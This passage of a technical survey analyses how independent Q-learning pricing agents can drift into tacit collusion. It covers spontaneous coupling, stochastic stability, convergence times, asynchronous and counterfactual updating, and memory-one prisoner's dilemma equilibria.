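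If ε is at or above the threshold, two agents with identical starting estimates always end at the resting point where both prefer defection. If ε is below it, there is a second resting point, on the boundary, where the agents are indifferent between the two actions. Both of an agent's estimates then equal

$$\frac{1+g+\sqrt{(g-1)\left(g-1-\varepsilon g+\tfrac{\varepsilon^2 g}{2}\right)}}{1-\delta}$$

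and the starting estimates decide which of the two points the agents reach. Roughly speaking, they get stuck in defection if they start out preferring it and expect no more from cooperation than mutual defection pays.

The threshold comes from the two cut-offs on the boundary. As ε rises, v<sub>C</sub> falls and v<sub>D</sub> rises, and they meet when the second factor under the square root is zero, at ε = 1 − √((2 − g)/g). For larger ε, v<sub>D</sub> is higher than v<sub>C</sub>. Sliding paths then drift down the boundary without meeting a rest point until they reach v<sub>D</sub>, where they leave the boundary on the defection side.

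At the cooperative resting point, the share of time for which cooperation is preferred simplifies to

$$\tau = \frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)}\sqrt{1-\frac{\varepsilon g(2-\varepsilon)}{2(g-1)}}$$

It is one half at the threshold and approaches 1 as exploration becomes rare.

| g | Gain from defecting | Threshold for ε | Cooperation preferred when ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 86% |
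| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 97% |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 99% |

When g = 1.8, agents would have to act at random two thirds of the time before cooperation became impossible. With ε = 0.1, the value used in the simulations, the cooperative point exists for every g above about 1.1. This fits the finding that the agents settled on defection only when g was low.

The cooperative resting point lies on the boundary, where the convergence theorem does not apply. Proposition 1 is proved for the smooth equations with Filippov's convention, and the claim that actual Q-learners behave this way near the boundary rests on simulations, which mostly support it. The formula for τ matches the simulated shares reasonably well. Banchio and Mantegazza also ran 50 simulations from each point on a grid of starting estimates with g = 1.8. Wherever the equations predicted cooperation, the agents cooperated more than half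 the time in every run. Where the equations predicted defection, some runs still ended in cooperation, so randomness can move agents out of the defecting region even though the smooth path never leaves it.

### Spontaneous coupling

The equations show that agents can cooperate, and the individual updates show how. Take g = 1.8, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.9, and suppose an agent values both actions at about 35. One round changes its estimate for the action it has just taken by these amounts, and leaves the other estimate alone:

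| Action taken | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| C | +0.005 | −0.085 |
| D | +0.015 | −0.075 |

Defection has the higher payoff in both columns, but the agent observes only one entry per round. While both agents cooperate, their estimates for cooperation rise slowly. Occasionally one agent, A, defects by chance, and its estimate for defection rises by three times as much. After enough of these chance defections, A's estimate for defection exceeds its estimate for cooperation, and A begins to defect regularly.

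B is still cooperating, and its estimate for cooperation drops by 0.085 a round. B soon prefers defection too, and once both are defecting, their estimates for defection drop by 0.075 a round. Neither cooperates except by accident, so their estimates for cooperation hardly change. A's estimate was formed while B was still cooperating. Before long, both agents estimate that defection is worse than cooperation, and they return to cooperation at about the same time. Because they return together, cooperation again yields a high payoff, which seems to confirm the old estimate. A never learns how low its payoff would be if it cooperated for long against a defector.

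Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The agents learn independently, but their estimates rise and fall together. B switches to defection because its own estimate is falling, not to retaliate against A. An observer who saw only the actions might still mistake the period of mutual defection for a price war that punishes A. For this reason, Banchio and Mantegazza regard the coupling as a form of collusion, although it would not meet the stricter definition that requires a reward-punishment scheme.

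More exploration weakens the coupling because agents update their estimate of the less-played action more often. An agent that often tries cooperation while its rival defects will lower its estimate of cooperation's value before the two have a chance to return to cooperation together.

The cycle depends on the agents switching at nearly the same time, which they don't always do. In simulations of a prisoner's dilemma in *Learned Collusion* (2023), phases of joint cooperation alternated quickly with disorganised phases, in which the agents mostly defected together or one of them defected alone. The disorganised phases lasted long enough to lower the estimates, and the agents then fell into long spells of defection. These results are compatible with the simulations of the investment game, because the payoffs and learning parameters differed, but coupling evidently doesn't guarantee that agents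 cooperate most of the time.

### Why uniform learning rates remove it

Suppose an agent revised both estimates at the same rate, whichever action it had taken. In the investment game, the reward from defecting is always 2 − g above the reward from cooperating, and the discounted value of the best action is the same in both updates, so it cancels. The gap between the estimates then obeys a single equation, whatever the rival does:

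$$\frac{d(Q_D-Q_C)}{dt} = \alpha\left[(2-g)-(Q_D-Q_C)\right]$$

The gap converges to 2 − g, which is positive, so from some point on the agent always prefers defection. The path crosses the boundary at most once and so cannot slide along it.

Banchio and Mantegazza prove this for any game with a dominant strategy (an action that is best whatever the others do) and for a broad class of learning rules that includes Q-learning. The other players may use any algorithm. A companion theorem shows that unequal rates are enough to cause the problem. In any prisoner's dilemma, identical agents have a resting point on the boundary for a range of learning rates.

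One way to equalise the rates is counterfactual updating, in which the agent also calculates what the action it did not take would have earned and updates that action's estimate. In the investment game this only requires adding or subtracting 2 − g, but in a market the agent would need the rival's price and a model of demand.

Banchio and Mantegazza give a pricing example with two firms, no costs and two possible prices, 0.5 and 2. Demand is 3 minus the lower price, and firms that charge the same price share it. Each firm earns 1 if both charge 2, and 0.625 if both charge 0.5. A firm that undercuts its rival earns 1.25, and the rival earns nothing. Agents that revise only the estimate for the price they charged can settle on the high price, but with counterfactual updating they reach the low price from every starting point.

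The conclusion also holds in a market that Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had simulated, with 100 prices and a unit cost of 2, even though no single price is dominant there. Agents with equal rates and little exploration abandon dominated prices one after another until only the two lowest prices above cost, 2.03 and 2.13, remain.

The same coupling can divide a market. In another simulation, two advertisers' agents choose which of three keywords to bid on, and bidding on all three is dominant. In 18 of 50 runs, each agent learned not to bid on its rival's brand name, which raised the expected payoff from 0.3 to 0.6 a round. A platform could help bidders avoid this by telling them what alternative bids would have earned. Google's display auctions already do something similar by reporting the lowest bid that would have won.

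### How much the proof owes to statelessness

The proof works only if the agents have no states and start with identical estimates. With one period of memory, there would be sixteen Q-values instead of four. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, consider a complete analysis of learners with this memory intractable when they explore at a constant rate.

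The method fails even for stateless agents when their initial estimates differ. Banchio and Mantegazza followed the full four-dimensional equations from two almost identical starting points, and the distance between the paths grew by about 20 orders of magnitude. Such growth is characteristic of chaos, which they write rules out any analysis of stability.

Filippov's method also has a problem when the two agents' estimates can differ, because each agent then has its own boundary, and a path could slide along both where they meet. Agents with identical estimates always switch together, so the weighted average only has to combine mutual cooperation with mutual defection. If they can switch separately, the average must also include the cases in which one cooperates and the other defects. Filippov's rule then no longer determines a unique motion. A later refinement does, but it gives no resting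 point. With g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1, sliding along both boundaries would require estimates worth more than 3.72 a period. Mutual cooperation pays only 3.6, so the estimates fall until the path stops sliding along both.

In practice, any two Q-learners will soon have different estimates even if they start with the same ones, because one will explore when the other doesn't. The cooperative resting point therefore applies only to the idealised case in which their estimates stay identical. In simulations of the chaotic system without this symmetry, the agents spent over 90 percent of their time in a small area where each valued cooperation and defection almost equally, and they kept cycling between the two. These simulations support the account of coupling but don't prove it.

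Unequal exploration rates cause similar problems. Conjeaud (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, studies memoryless Q-learners in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, and considers their behaviour impossible to describe analytically for general pairs of rates. There is a proof for the special case where only one agent explores, and in that case both end up preferring to defect. Eventually the exploring agent defects for long enough to push the other's estimated value of cooperation below the value of permanent mutual defection. The agent that never explores then never tries cooperation again, and its rival learns to defect in response.

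Conjeaud then lets the owners choose their agents' exploration rates before play begins, and proves that both earn more than the Nash payoff in every equilibrium of this larger game. In simulations of the investment game, an agent that explored more than its rival sooner discovered the benefits of defecting, and exploited the slower learner for a while. Each owner therefore has a reason to raise its agent's rate, and equilibrium rates tended to be higher than those that would have maximised joint profit. Coupling can persist when the agents differ somewhat, but it is then less profitable.

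### Repricing at different times

All of this assumes that both agents reprice at the same time, including the proof, where the random clock ticks for both at once. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* tests what happens when they don't. Each of two firms keeps its price until its own random clock ticks. Whenever one firm updates, the other also updates with probability q. At q = 1 the firms always reprice together, and at q = 0 their clocks are independent.

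The stateless agents in these simulations chose from 20 prices in a market like that of Calvano and colleagues. At any exploration rate, the collusion index rose with q. When q was low, there was hardly any collusion, apart from the mechanical effect of random high prices when agents explored often.

A smaller experiment shows that independent updating breaks the coupling. Two agents choosing between a high and a low price first updated simultaneously 100,000 times and went through the usual cycles. The experimenters then switched them to independent clocks. The estimates fell steadily, and the agents ended up charging the low price most of the time. When an agent's estimate for the low price fell enough that it tried the high one, its rival was not due to update and kept its price low. The high price therefore earned little, and the agent abandoned it before the rival updated.

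Whether stateless coupling is a realistic danger thus depends on the market. Bidders in a repeated auction act simultaneously by design, whereas online shops tend to reprice when stock runs down or traffic surges. Governments occasionally require sellers to reprice simultaneously. Since 2001, Western Australia has made petrol stations change their prices at the same time once a day, and most research on the scheme finds higher prices and tacit collusion. But petrol stations can see each other's prices, so the research is not evidence about stateless learners.

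The study repeated the test on agents with memory, and the result depended on what they remembered. Agents that chose prices based on their own last price and the rival's current one kept a very high collusion index even with independent clocks. They also still responded to forced price cuts with a recognisable pattern of punishment and recovery, which a clustering program could distinguish from the reactions of untrained agents.

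Other agents saw only the rival's average price since their own last update. At low values of q, these agents showed little sign of punishment, and their collusion index was barely above that of agents pricing at random. Random pricing in this kind of market already produces prices well above the competitive level, so these agents' prices were also above it, but little of the excess came from learning.

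The comparison between stateless agents and agents with memory is loose because the stateless agents explored at a constant rate, while those with memory gradually stopped exploring, and because the simulations with memory used only ten runs for each value of q. Still, the gap between the two kinds of memory is wide, and the agents with memory differed only in what they saw of the rival's price.

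## Stateless agents in price competition: which prices survive rare exploration

Banchio and Mantegazza's equations describe agents that learn in tiny steps over a fixed stretch of time. Xu and Zhao avoid that approximation by keeping the learning rate fixed, letting stateless agents play forever, and only then making exploration rare. In a class of games that includes price competition, the agents end up at the Nash equilibrium whatever their starting estimates, but this can take longer than any market will last.

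### Counting random moves

Their main tool is stochastic stability, which Foster and Young introduced in 1990. A system may have several rest points, where it would stay forever if nobody acted at random. With a little exploration, the system moves between them and, in the long run, spends a share of its time at each. A rest point is stochastically stable if its share stays above zero as the exploration rate goes to zero.

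Waltman and Kaymak (2006), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning*, analysed Q-learners in this limit. Their stateless agents play the prisoner's dilemma with a learning rate of 1 and no weight on future payoffs, so each estimate is simply what the action earned the last time. Take the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 from the first section, and suppose both agents value cooperation at 3 and defection at 1. Without exploration they would cooperate for ever. If agent A defects once at random, this happens:

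| Period | A plays | B plays | A's estimates for C and D | B's estimates for C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 |
| 1 | D (at random) | C | 3 and 5 | 0 and 1 |
| 2 | D | D | 3 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| 3 | C | D | 0 and 1 | 0 and 5 |
| 4 | D | D | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

The agents have reached the other rest point, mutual defection, and a single random move cannot get them out. If A alone tries cooperation, it earns 0 and its estimate stays at 0. To leave, both have to cooperate by chance in the same period.

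An ε-greedy agent picks the action it doesn't prefer with probability ε/2. Cooperation therefore breaks down with probability of about ε per period and returns with probability ε²/4. With ε = 0.01, a spell of cooperation lasts about 100 periods and a spell of defection about 40,000. The share of time spent cooperating is roughly ε/4, which goes to zero as ε does, so only mutual defection is stochastically stable. Waltman and Kaymak prove this for all prisoner's dilemma payoffs they consider.

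They get a different answer for Boltzmann exploration, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its estimate divided by a "temperature". Such an agent seldom tries an action it rates far below the best one. To leave cooperation, one agent has to try an action it rates R − P lower, while to leave defection, two agents each have to try one they rate P − S lower. As the temperature goes to zero, the agents cooperate if R − P is greater than 2(P − S) and defect if it is less. In the example, the two quantities are equal, and the agents cooperate a third of the time.

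Waltman and Kaymak also simulated lower learning rates, with exploration that declined over 500,000 periods. For ε-greedy agents and payoffs of 10, 9, 1 and 0, the number of runs that ended in mutual cooperation, out of 50 at each learning rate, was 0 at a rate of 1, 1 at 0.5, 30 at 0.2 and 48 at 0.05. With a mutual cooperation payoff of 6 and a mutual defection payoff of 2 or 3, no run ended in cooperation at any learning rate. For the first set of payoffs, the prediction therefore fails almost completely at the low learning rates common in pricing simulations, although Waltman and Kaymak describe their predictions as quite robust.

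A lower learning rate makes the agents slower to leave cooperation. With a rate of 0.1 and the original payoffs, A's random defection raises its estimate for defection only from 1 to 1.4, and both agents keep cooperating. A needs seven random defections before it prefers defection. Until then, each one takes the agents to a new rest point where they still cooperate but A's estimate for defection is a little higher, so every step needs only one random move. To leave defection, both agents must cooperate by chance in the same period four times, and whenever one cooperates alone, its estimate for cooperation drops by a tenth.

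*Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma* (Dolgopolov, 2024) extended the analysis to all learning rates. As experimentation stops, a closed-form relation between the learning rate and the payoffs determines whether the agents cooperate or defect. The findings also apply to pairs of agents that experiment in different ways. Under ε-greedy exploration, Xu and Zhao's theorem implies that agents defect at every learning rate, so the learning rate can change the outcome only under other rules, such as Boltzmann exploration, where the size of each update affects the probability of the next random move.

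### Games in which undercutting pays

Xu and Zhao allow any number of actions and agents that care about the future. Two agents choose from the same ranked list, which for pricing runs from the lowest price to the highest. The payoffs must meet four conditions:

- If both agents choose the same action, they earn more the higher it is.
- An agent that chooses a higher action than its rival gets a fixed payoff, which is lower than that from any tie.
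- At every tie above the lowest action, an agent could earn more by choosing some lower action.
- An agent never earns less because its rival chose a higher action.

The only Nash equilibrium is then for both to choose the lowest action. The class includes the prisoner's dilemma, with defection as the lower action, and Bertrand competition with identical products and prices below the monopoly level. It also includes auctions in which the winner pays its own bid, the rival's bid or an amount in between, where higher bids count as lower actions. It excludes the market that Calvano and colleagues study, in which the firm with the higher price keeps some of its customers. Xu and Zhao cover that kind of market and Cournot competition in a companion paper.

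Their simulated market has two firms with no costs, one unit of demand from buyers who will pay up to 1, and 100 prices from 0.1 to 1. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and both agents charge 1. Each earns 0.5 a period, and its estimate of the value of charging 1 approaches 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. If all their estimates for other prices are below 5 and neither agent explores, both will keep charging 1.

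According to Xu and Zhao's first proposition, the same is true of every price on the list, and without exploration the agents always end up sharing one of these prices. They cannot keep charging different prices, because the firm with the higher price sells nothing. Its estimate of what that price earns falls until it prefers the lowest price, which always earns something. They cannot keep alternating between two shared prices either, because their prices would have to differ along the way. So any price cycle ends once exploration stops, and the agents can be left at a high price. This fits Lambin's view that insufficient exploration causes the high prices.

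Rare but permanent exploration changes the result. Xu and Zhao prove that only one set of joint estimates is then stochastically stable. In the example, both agents value the lowest price at 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5. They value every other price at 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, because it would earn nothing now and they would return to the lowest price afterwards. If one agent tries a higher price by chance, it earns nothing and its estimate for that price stays at 0.45, so it still prefers the lowest price.

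The theorem covers ε-greedy exploration and any other rule under which the probability of each random action shrinks in proportion to ε, but not Boltzmann exploration. The proof treats the joint estimates as a finite Markov chain because computers store numbers with limited precision.

### Price cycles that wear down the estimates

Q-learners overrate low prices, which interrupts the undercutting that might otherwise bring prices down to 0.1. Suppose both agents charge 1 and one of them tries 0.1 at random. It wins the whole market and earns 0.1, and the update adds the discounted value of its best price, 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Its estimate for 0.1 therefore moves towards 4.6, even though charging 0.1 forever is worth at most 1. Starting all estimates too high has the same effect.

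When the agents later undercut each other down to such an overrated price, the winner still lowers its estimate. Both agents then jump back to higher prices and start a new round of undercutting. If Xu and Zhao had ranked the rest points by price alone, each jump would have counted as a move backwards.

They rank the joint estimates instead. While an agent charges the price it prefers, only the estimate for that price changes. The agent gives up the price when this estimate falls below the estimate for another price, which has stayed the same. So, ties aside, the estimate must be lower when the agent gives up the price than when it adopted it. Prices may cycle, but each cycle reduces the excess in the estimates for low prices.

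To turn this into a ranking, Xu and Zhao construct a sequence of events in which only agent 2 explores. They compare agent 1's estimates at two rest points, starting from the lowest price. At the first price where the estimates differ, the rest point with the lower estimate counts as closer to Nash. If the estimates are the same for all prices below those the agents charge, the rest point with the lower shared price is closer. If the shared price is also the same, the closer rest point is the one where agent 2 has a higher estimate for a particular profitable undercut.

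From any rest point above the lowest price, a single random undercut by agent 2 can lead to another rest point closer to Nash. If agent 1 follows to a lower price and later abandons it, its estimate for that price has fallen. Otherwise, either the undercut persists or agent 2's estimate for the undercut price at least rises. Since there are finitely many rest points, a chain of such steps must end at the lowest price. Further single moves then bring the remaining estimates to their Nash values.

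Leaving the Nash rest point takes two random moves in the same period, which is rarer than a single random move by a factor of order ε. The proof uses a method from Young (1993), which adds up the random moves needed to reach each rest point from all the others. The Nash rest point has the lowest total.

### How long convergence takes

The agents can reach the Nash price through this chain of steps, but in practice agent 1 explores too. Whenever it randomly tries a low price, it can raise the estimate that the last round of undercutting had lowered.

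Xu and Zhao simulated their market with an exploration rate of 10<sup>−10</sup>, using a formula to skip the long stretches in which nothing random happens. They measure time in units of 1/ε periods, so a time of 100 means that each agent has explored about 100 times. They then fitted a random walk of length L that ends at the Nash price. In each unit of time, the walk moves one step forward with probability p, one step back with probability q, and otherwise stays put. If r stands for the ratio q/p, the expected time from the far end is

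$$H = \frac{1}{p-q}\left(L + q\,\frac{r^L-1}{p-q}\right)$$

when p and q differ. If p is larger, the time grows roughly in proportion to L. If q is larger, it grows exponentially.

Two parts of the learning rate matter for these quantities. The part α<sub>1</sub> = α(1 − δ) is the weight on what the agent actually earned, and α<sub>2</sub> = αδ is the weight on its best current estimate, which is what inflates the estimates for low prices. When both agents explore at random, the fit is approximately

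$$L = 0.116\,\alpha_1^{-1.563}, \qquad p = 0.037 + 0.347\,\alpha_2, \qquad q = 0.031 + 0.609\,\alpha_2$$

Backward steps become more likely than forward ones once α<sub>2</sub> exceeds about 0.023. Putting these values into the formula for H gives the following rough times:

| Learning rate | Discount factor | Expected time, in units of 1/ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 2,700 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 20 million |
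| 0.1 | 0.9 | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 12 million |
| 0.02 | 0.75 | 200,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.75 | 300,000 |

The time grows faster than exponentially in the discount factor, because a higher discount factor lengthens the walk and makes backward steps more likely. The 10<sup>18</sup> figure is an extrapolation, since Xu and Zhao stopped their simulations at around 10<sup>10</sup>. However, the model also predicted the results of new simulations outside the range used to fit it.

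Lowering the learning rate slows convergence by lengthening the walk, but speeds it by reducing the inflation. At a discount factor of 0.75, convergence time first rises as the learning rate falls. It then drops sharply when forward steps become more likely than backward ones, and rises again because the walk keeps getting longer. At discount factors of 0.5 and 0.25, the walk is still short when this switch happens, so convergence time keeps rising as the learning rate falls.

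If agents reprice every hour and explore once in 100,000 periods, the shortest time in the table, 2,700 units, is about 31,000 years. The theorem is therefore compatible with simulations in which stateless agents keep prices high, and it offers buyers little protection.

Convergence is much faster if at least one agent never explores unprofitable prices. The longest average convergence time in those simulations was about 140,000 units, compared with over six billion when both agents explored at random. This also explains Lambin's result for markets with a late entrant. The incumbent has stopped exploring by the time the entrant arrives, so its inflated estimates fall permanently, and both firms reach the Nash price.

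Xu and Zhao explain a puzzle about auctions in the same way. Banchio and Skrzypacz had found that Q-learners bid competitively when the winner pays the second-highest bid but not when it pays its own. Both formats lead to the same equilibrium in the long run, but convergence takes far longer when winners pay their own bids. A bidder that experiments with a high bid and wins must then pay the full bid, so more of its experiments are unprofitable.

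### Two ways of taking the limit

Banchio and Mantegazza found a resting point at which stateless agents cooperate most of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, a game that also belongs to Xu and Zhao's class. The two results are compatible because they take different limits. Banchio and Mantegazza's continuous-time approximation shrinks the learning rate while holding the time horizon and exploration rate fixed. Xu and Zhao's stochastic stability analysis keeps the learning rate fixed and lets time run without limit before exploration vanishes. Agents can therefore stay close to the path given by the continuous-time approximation for a long time and still leave it eventually.

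They leave it because their estimates diverge when one agent explores and the other doesn't. Xu and Zhao's argument that the agents reach the Nash equilibrium relies on this divergence. They regard the cycles that Banchio and Mantegazza call spontaneous coupling as superficial, since the estimates can still be moving towards Nash during those cycles.

Xu and Zhao also tested the approximation's predictions in the investment game, where a higher growth factor g means a smaller gain from defecting. The approximation predicts more cooperation when exploration is rarer, but in the simulations, cutting the exploration rate from 0.1 to 10<sup>−5</sup> reduced cooperation for g up to 1.6. It also predicts that the discount factor has no effect on cooperation, but lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.01 reduced cooperation over the same range. With the lower exploration rate and a learning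 rate of 0.005, the agents eventually settled on mutual defection even at g = 1.87, where defecting gains only 0.13 a period.

Xu and Zhao blame the finite size of the learning steps. But reducing the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.005 at the low exploration rate moved the simulations further from the equations. A likely reason is that 0.005 is still large for agents that explore so rarely. At that exploration rate, an agent goes about 100,000 periods between random moves, long enough for its estimate of the preferred action to settle almost completely each time. The random updates therefore arrive one by one, instead of many small ones blending together as the smooth path requires.

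Neither limit describes what happens when agents explore at a substantial rate for a long time. In Conjeaud's model, owners choose their agents' exploration rates and earn more than the Nash payoff in equilibrium, so they have no reason to choose the vanishing rates covered by Xu and Zhao's theorem.

### Learning from prices not charged

Counterfactual updating removes the need to wait for random moves. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, compared it with ordinary updating in a market with identical products, a unit cost of 2 and a monopoly price of 10. The agents ignored future profits, started with estimates above any possible profit, and always charged the price they rated highest. With ordinary updating, prices settled after at most 4,600 periods at a median of 8.34, and the lowest price in 100 runs was 5.06. With counterfactual updating, all 100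 runs reached 2.13, one of the two Nash prices, after about 105 periods.

Suppose both agents charge 8 and earn 3 each. An agent with counterfactual updating can calculate that a price just below 8 would have earned it almost 6. It revises all its estimates at the same rate, so the estimate for the lower price soon overtakes the one for 8. More generally, the highest price still in use cannot survive, because some lower price earns at least as much against every price the rival charges, and strictly more when the rival charges that highest price. Xu and Zhao use this argument to prove that, in their class of games, play can settle only at the Nash rest point, from any starting estimates and with no exploration.

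Asker and colleagues let ordinary agents experiment randomly for twice as long as the original agents had taken to settle, but this had only limited success in reducing prices. Telling the agents that demand falls as price rises worked far better. An agent that has sold one unit at 7 can then infer that it would have sold at least one at 6, for a profit of at least 4, and at most one at 8, for a profit of at most 6. It can correct any estimate outside these bounds without needing the rival's price or the exact demand.

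Counterfactual updating does not always help. Xu and Zhao cite work by Decarolis and co-authors in which it made bidding less competitive in an auction with several equilibria. It also works less well when agents have states. Asker and colleagues gave agents last period's prices as a state and some weight on future profits. Counterfactual updating then led to lower prices than ordinary updating, but still above the competitive level. One reason is that an agent with memory can correctly conclude that undercutting would reduce its future profits. But when Asker and colleagues compared these agents with stateless ones, they found that a significant part of the excess over the competitive price had nothing to do with punishment.

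### What a state does to the proof

A finite chain of joint estimates becomes much larger when agents have states. In the prisoner's dilemma, two stateless agents have four estimates between them. If each estimate can take 100 values, there are 100<sup>4</sup>, or 100 million, possible combinations. With one period of memory, the agents have sixteen estimates and four possible states, which makes 4 × 10<sup>32</sup> combinations. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, the chain includes 6,750 estimates and 225 states.

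A larger number of joint estimates would not by itself invalidate the proof, because Xu and Zhao never list them. They only need a ranking in which one random move can always bring the agents closer to Nash. For that step to work, a profitable undercut must raise the agent's estimate for undercutting. This holds for stateless agents because the future value added to the estimate doesn't depend on what they just did.

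With memory, the same random move can have the opposite effect. Suppose two agents play the one-period grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.9, and their estimates are correct along the path of play. After mutual cooperation, cooperating again is worth 30. A random defection earns 5 and leads to a state worth 10, so the agent's estimate for defection moves towards 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. If the estimate was 20 before, it falls, and defection looks worse than it did.

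Rest points are also harder to describe for agents with memory. When two such agents keep charging the same prices, they visit only one state, and each updates only one row of its table. The other rows keep the values the agents last learned. A single random move can send the agents through several of those rows, so its effect depends on estimates that may be very old. The agents can also settle into a repeating sequence of prices instead of a single rest point.

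Stochastic stability can still be defined for such agents, but Xu and Zhao's argument does not imply that it would select the stage game's Nash price. Wang and Wu apply the concept to general Markov games, using a learning rule that selects collusion.

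## The prisoner's dilemma with one period of memory: what makes the proof harder

In this example of the prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 4 for defecting alone, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. If each Q-learner sees what both players did last period, it is always in one of four states, CC, CD, DC or DD (its own action comes first), and it keeps two estimates for each state, one per action. This memory leaves the payoffs unchanged, but it causes problems at nearly every step of the methods that worked for stateless agents.

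### Sixteen estimates and eight boundaries

A greedy policy takes the higher-rated action in every state. A stateless agent has only two such policies, "cooperate" and "defect". An agent with four states has 2<sup>4</sup> = 16, so two agents have 256 pairs of policies.

| | Stateless | One period of memory | Two periods of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Q-values per agent | 2 | 8 | 32 |
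| Greedy policies per agent | 2 | 16 | 65,536 |
| Pairs of policies | 4 | 256 | 4.3 billion |

For n firms that choose among m prices and remember k periods, which gives m<sup>nk</sup> states, the other counts are

$$\text{Q-values per agent} = m^{nk+1}, \qquad \text{greedy policies per agent} = m^{(m^{nk})}$$

and raising the last number to the power n gives the number of policy combinations. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, a single agent has about 4 × 10<sup>264</sup> greedy policies. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) considers five sellers with 20 prices and three periods of memory, and calls Q-learning with a table impractical there. Each agent would need about 7 × 10<sup>20</sup> Q-values even if it kept estimates only for its own prices.

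Memory makes a proof harder by adding boundaries where an agent's behaviour changes abruptly. An ε-greedy agent has one wherever its two estimates for a state are equal, so a stateless agent has one boundary and an agent with one period of memory has four. With two such agents, the eight boundaries divide the sixteen-dimensional space of joint estimates into 256 regions, one for each pair of policies, and each region has its own equations of motion. Filippov's method, which Banchio and Mantegazza applied to a single boundary, would have to handle paths that slide along several boundaries at once. The size of the tables doesn't rule out a proof by itself, since Watkins and Dayan's theorem for a single agent covers tables of any finite size.

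Banchio and Mantegazza reduced the problem to a single boundary by assuming that both agents have identical estimates. With one period of memory, the same assumption still leaves eight estimates and four boundaries, and identical estimates no longer make the agents act alike. If A cooperates and B defects, A is in state CD and B is in state DC, so they look up different rows of their tables and may act differently in the next period.

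### Three equilibria where there was one

The stage game has a single Nash equilibrium. Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, looked for the equilibria among agents with one period of memory. They let the two players take turns, each learning an optimal policy while the other's stayed fixed. For each of the 16 policies, they then assumed that both players used it, solved for the eight Q-values, and checked whether the policy took the better action in all four states.

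Apart from borderline discount factors, three policies pass:

- Always defect passes at every discount factor.
- Grim trigger, which cooperates only after CC, passes if δ is above (T − R)/(T − P).
- Win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates after CC and DD, passes if δ is above (T − R)/(R − P) and T + P is less than 2R.

With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and no exploration, grim trigger needs a discount factor δ of at least 1/3 to sustain cooperation. Win-stay, lose-shift needs at least 1/2 because it punishes a defection for only one period. A player who defects against it gets 4, then 1 in a period of mutual defection, and then 3 again. Only the first two periods differ from steady cooperation, so defecting is not profitable if 3 + 3δ ≥ 4 + δ.

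The Q-values for δ = 0.9 are useful for everything that follows. Here they are multiplied by 1 − δ, which turns them into payoffs per period:

| Last period | Always defect: C / D | Grim trigger: C / D | Win-stay, lose-shift: C / D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.90 / 1.00 | 3.00 / 1.30 | 3.00 / 2.92 |
| CD or DC | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 1.00 | 2.52 / 2.80 |
| DD | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 1.00 | 3.00 / 2.92 |

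Win-stay, lose-shift earns three times as much as always defect, but its smallest gap between the better and the worse action is slightly narrower, at 0.08 compared with 0.10.

Tit-for-tat, which copies the rival's last action, is not on the list because it is not a best reply to itself. After one player has defected alone, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting, and each averages 2 a period. Either could return both to 3 a period by cooperating once when the rule calls for defection.

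Usui and Ueda left open whether the players could be in equilibrium while using different policies. Meylahn and Janssen (2022), in *Limiting dynamics for Q-learning with memory one*, used computer algebra to work through the best replies for all 256 pairs of policies and found no such equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. They also analysed the stag hunt and the hawk-dove game, and found that win-stay, lose-shift was the only policy that could form an equilibrium in all three games.

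### Some histories hardly ever occur

How often a Q-learner revises an estimate depends on what both agents are currently doing. Suppose each explores at a rate of 0.1, which means that it takes its less-preferred action 5 percent of the time. If both agents keep the same policy for a long time, they spend these shares of it in each state:

| Policy of both agents | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
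| Always defect | 0.25% | 4.75% | 4.75% | 90.25% |
| Grim trigger | 2.5% | 4.75% | 4.75% | 88% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 81.7% | 4.75% | 4.75% | 8.8% |

Two agents that always defect reach CC only when both cooperate by accident. To update its estimate for cooperating after CC, an agent must then cooperate by accident again. This happens once in 8,000 periods on average, while the agent updates its estimate for defecting after DD in 86 percent of periods. The agent therefore updates the second estimate about 6,900 times as often as the first. For stateless agents at the same exploration rate, the ratio was 19. If the exploration rate falls to 0.01, the agent updates the first estimate about once in 8 million periods.

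These shares also jump whenever a policy changes, which complicates the kind of averaging that Banchio and Mantegazza used. If two agents switch from win-stay, lose-shift to constant defection, the CC row goes from the most visited to the least visited. The agents' value estimates for CC then stay almost unchanged, whether or not they are accurate.

One of Usui and Ueda's simulations shows how this can produce a wrong policy even when only one player is learning. The learner faced a fixed grim-trigger opponent in a game with payoffs of 6, 4, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.2. The best reply is to defect always, since defecting after mutual cooperation is worth 6.25 and cooperating is worth 5.25. The learner ended up with grim trigger instead. Its first defection made the opponent defect for good, so it could never again defect from mutual cooperation. With a learning rate of 0.2 and estimates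 that started at zero, that single try raised its estimate for defecting to only about 1.2. When Usui and Ueda made the opponent take the wrong action 1 percent of the time, mutual cooperation could recur and the learner found the best reply.

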